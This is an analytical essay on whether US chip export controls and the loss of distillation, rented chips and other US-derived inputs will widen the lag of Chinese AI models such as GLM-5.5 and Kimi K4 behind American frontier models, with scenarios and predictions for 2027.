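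China plans to raise output of advanced chips fivefold in one to two years, which would require it to grow between 2.2-fold and fivefold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. If China meets the plan in one year, its chip production will grow faster than Anthropic's spending, but if it takes two, Chinese developers will probably fall further behind in compute. The comparison is rough because more wafers don't guarantee more working chips, and higher spending doesn't buy a proportional amount of compute.

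A shortage of chips may not have been Chinese developers' main problem in the early years of the controls. In 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern sketched an "extreme bear case", partly for the sake of argument, in which lifting the controls would have changed little. Some advanced chips were cheap on Chinese wholesale markets, which Gwern attributed more to weak demand than to successful smuggling. If so, the controls of 2022 and 2023 had less effect at the time than they would now, when Chinese developers want to train much larger models.

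### Homegrown and US-derived capability

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese models' abilities into two groups. Homegrown capability comes from China's own compute, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, reinforcement learning tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and the use of American models in research. Rented Nvidia chips belong in the US-derived group too, although renting them was legal.

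The present lag depends on both groups together. Imagine a follower that is seven months behind and keeps pace with the leader. Some share of its progress is US-derived, and one day it loses all of that share. The leader continues at the same speed:

| Share of progress lost | Lag on the day of the cut-off | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 months | 8 months | 9 months |
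| 25% | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 13 months | 19 months |

All three followers look the same on the day of the cut-off, so a measurement taken then can't show which of them China resembles. Even a year later, the first two differ by less than today's estimates of the lag differ from each other. The table also assumes that the follower finds no substitute for what it has lost. Moonshot's switch to Google's and Meta's models makes that doubtful.

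tilmanr and Schaeffer raise the distinction because they want to know whether China would catch up if American companies deliberately slowed their research. Suppose the leader halved its pace and the follower lost all US-derived progress. If half of the follower's progress had been homegrown, both would now move at the same speed and the gap would stay at seven months of progress at the leader's original pace. If three-quarters had been homegrown, the follower would catch up in a little over two years. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is easier to stop than most of the other channels.

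The groups are hard to separate in practice. A researcher who trained in California and now works in Beijing is counted as a returnee in one list and as Chinese talent in the other. Distilled data and the models trained with it also remain useful to a developer after its access is cut off.

### How much the experiment can show

Chinese models got much closer to the frontier during the first two years of chip controls, according to SCSP's figures. This doesn't prove that compute is overrated, because China's developers still had H800s, smuggled chips, rented chips and American models to learn from. They stayed close while the controls made compute scarcer and more expensive, but nobody has yet seen what they can do without those chips and models.

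Late 2026 comes closer to a real cut-off, but too much changed at once. American companies strengthened their safeguards against distillation, the US government restricted access to rented chips, Z.ai attempted a much larger model, and the leading American models improved quickly. If GLM-5.5 is disappointing, any of these could be the reason.

The best evidence so far also comes from a few anonymous people, who may know what is happening inside the companies. But a company that is late has an incentive to blame Washington, and the prediction about Moonshot applies only if it loses all its overseas compute. Training a large model takes months, so the first models developed entirely under the new rule probably won't appear until well into 2027.

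Scarcity may have had benefits as well. DeepSeek had to organise V3's training around the H800's slow connections, and the methods it developed are still useful on better chips. If the controls encouraged this work, they set Chinese developers back less than one would expect from the number of missing chips. But DeepSeek might have found these methods anyway, and others too, if it had been able to run more experiments.

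Access to chips is not enough to keep a developer close to the frontier. Amazon faces no restrictions and is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, but Raschka put its open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Amazon may, however, have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into its flagship.

### What each view predicts for 2027

If the largest compute budget decides who leads, GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 should come out late and be further behind the frontier at release than K3 was. In April, Epoch AI expected the compute gap to widen in the short run, and the November rule strengthens that expectation. The published lag should then lengthen over the year. Moonshot, which depended on chips abroad, should slow down more than Chinese companies with large data centres at home.

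If followers can always catch up cheaply, the delays should be temporary. Chinese developers would find other models to distill, get more from post-training and buy more domestic chips, and their models would again be six to nine months behind by the end of 2027. Supporters of this view could accept a somewhat longer lag, because they care more about whether the leader can profit from its lead. They should expect American companies to keep cutting prices and most ordinary users to be satisfied with the cheaper models. If the lag grew to well over a year and American companies raised prices without losing customers, that would be strong evidence against their view.

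If the view that a different route can reach the frontier is right, losing access to American chips and models should give developers more reason to try something new. At least one of them should then produce an important ability before the leaders do, or match a current frontier model with about a tenth of the compute its developer used. New approaches often take years, so if neither happens in 2027, that would weaken this view without refuting it.

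A late release alone fits all three views. Scores on private tests will be more informative, especially if testers compare GLM-5.5 and K4 with the American models available on the same day. If K4 came out in July 2027 and matched models from January, Moonshot would have kept its position relative to American models despite the delay. If it only matched models from the summer of 2026, the restrictions would look much more effective, provided Moonshot had lost its overseas chips and had not just had a bad training run.
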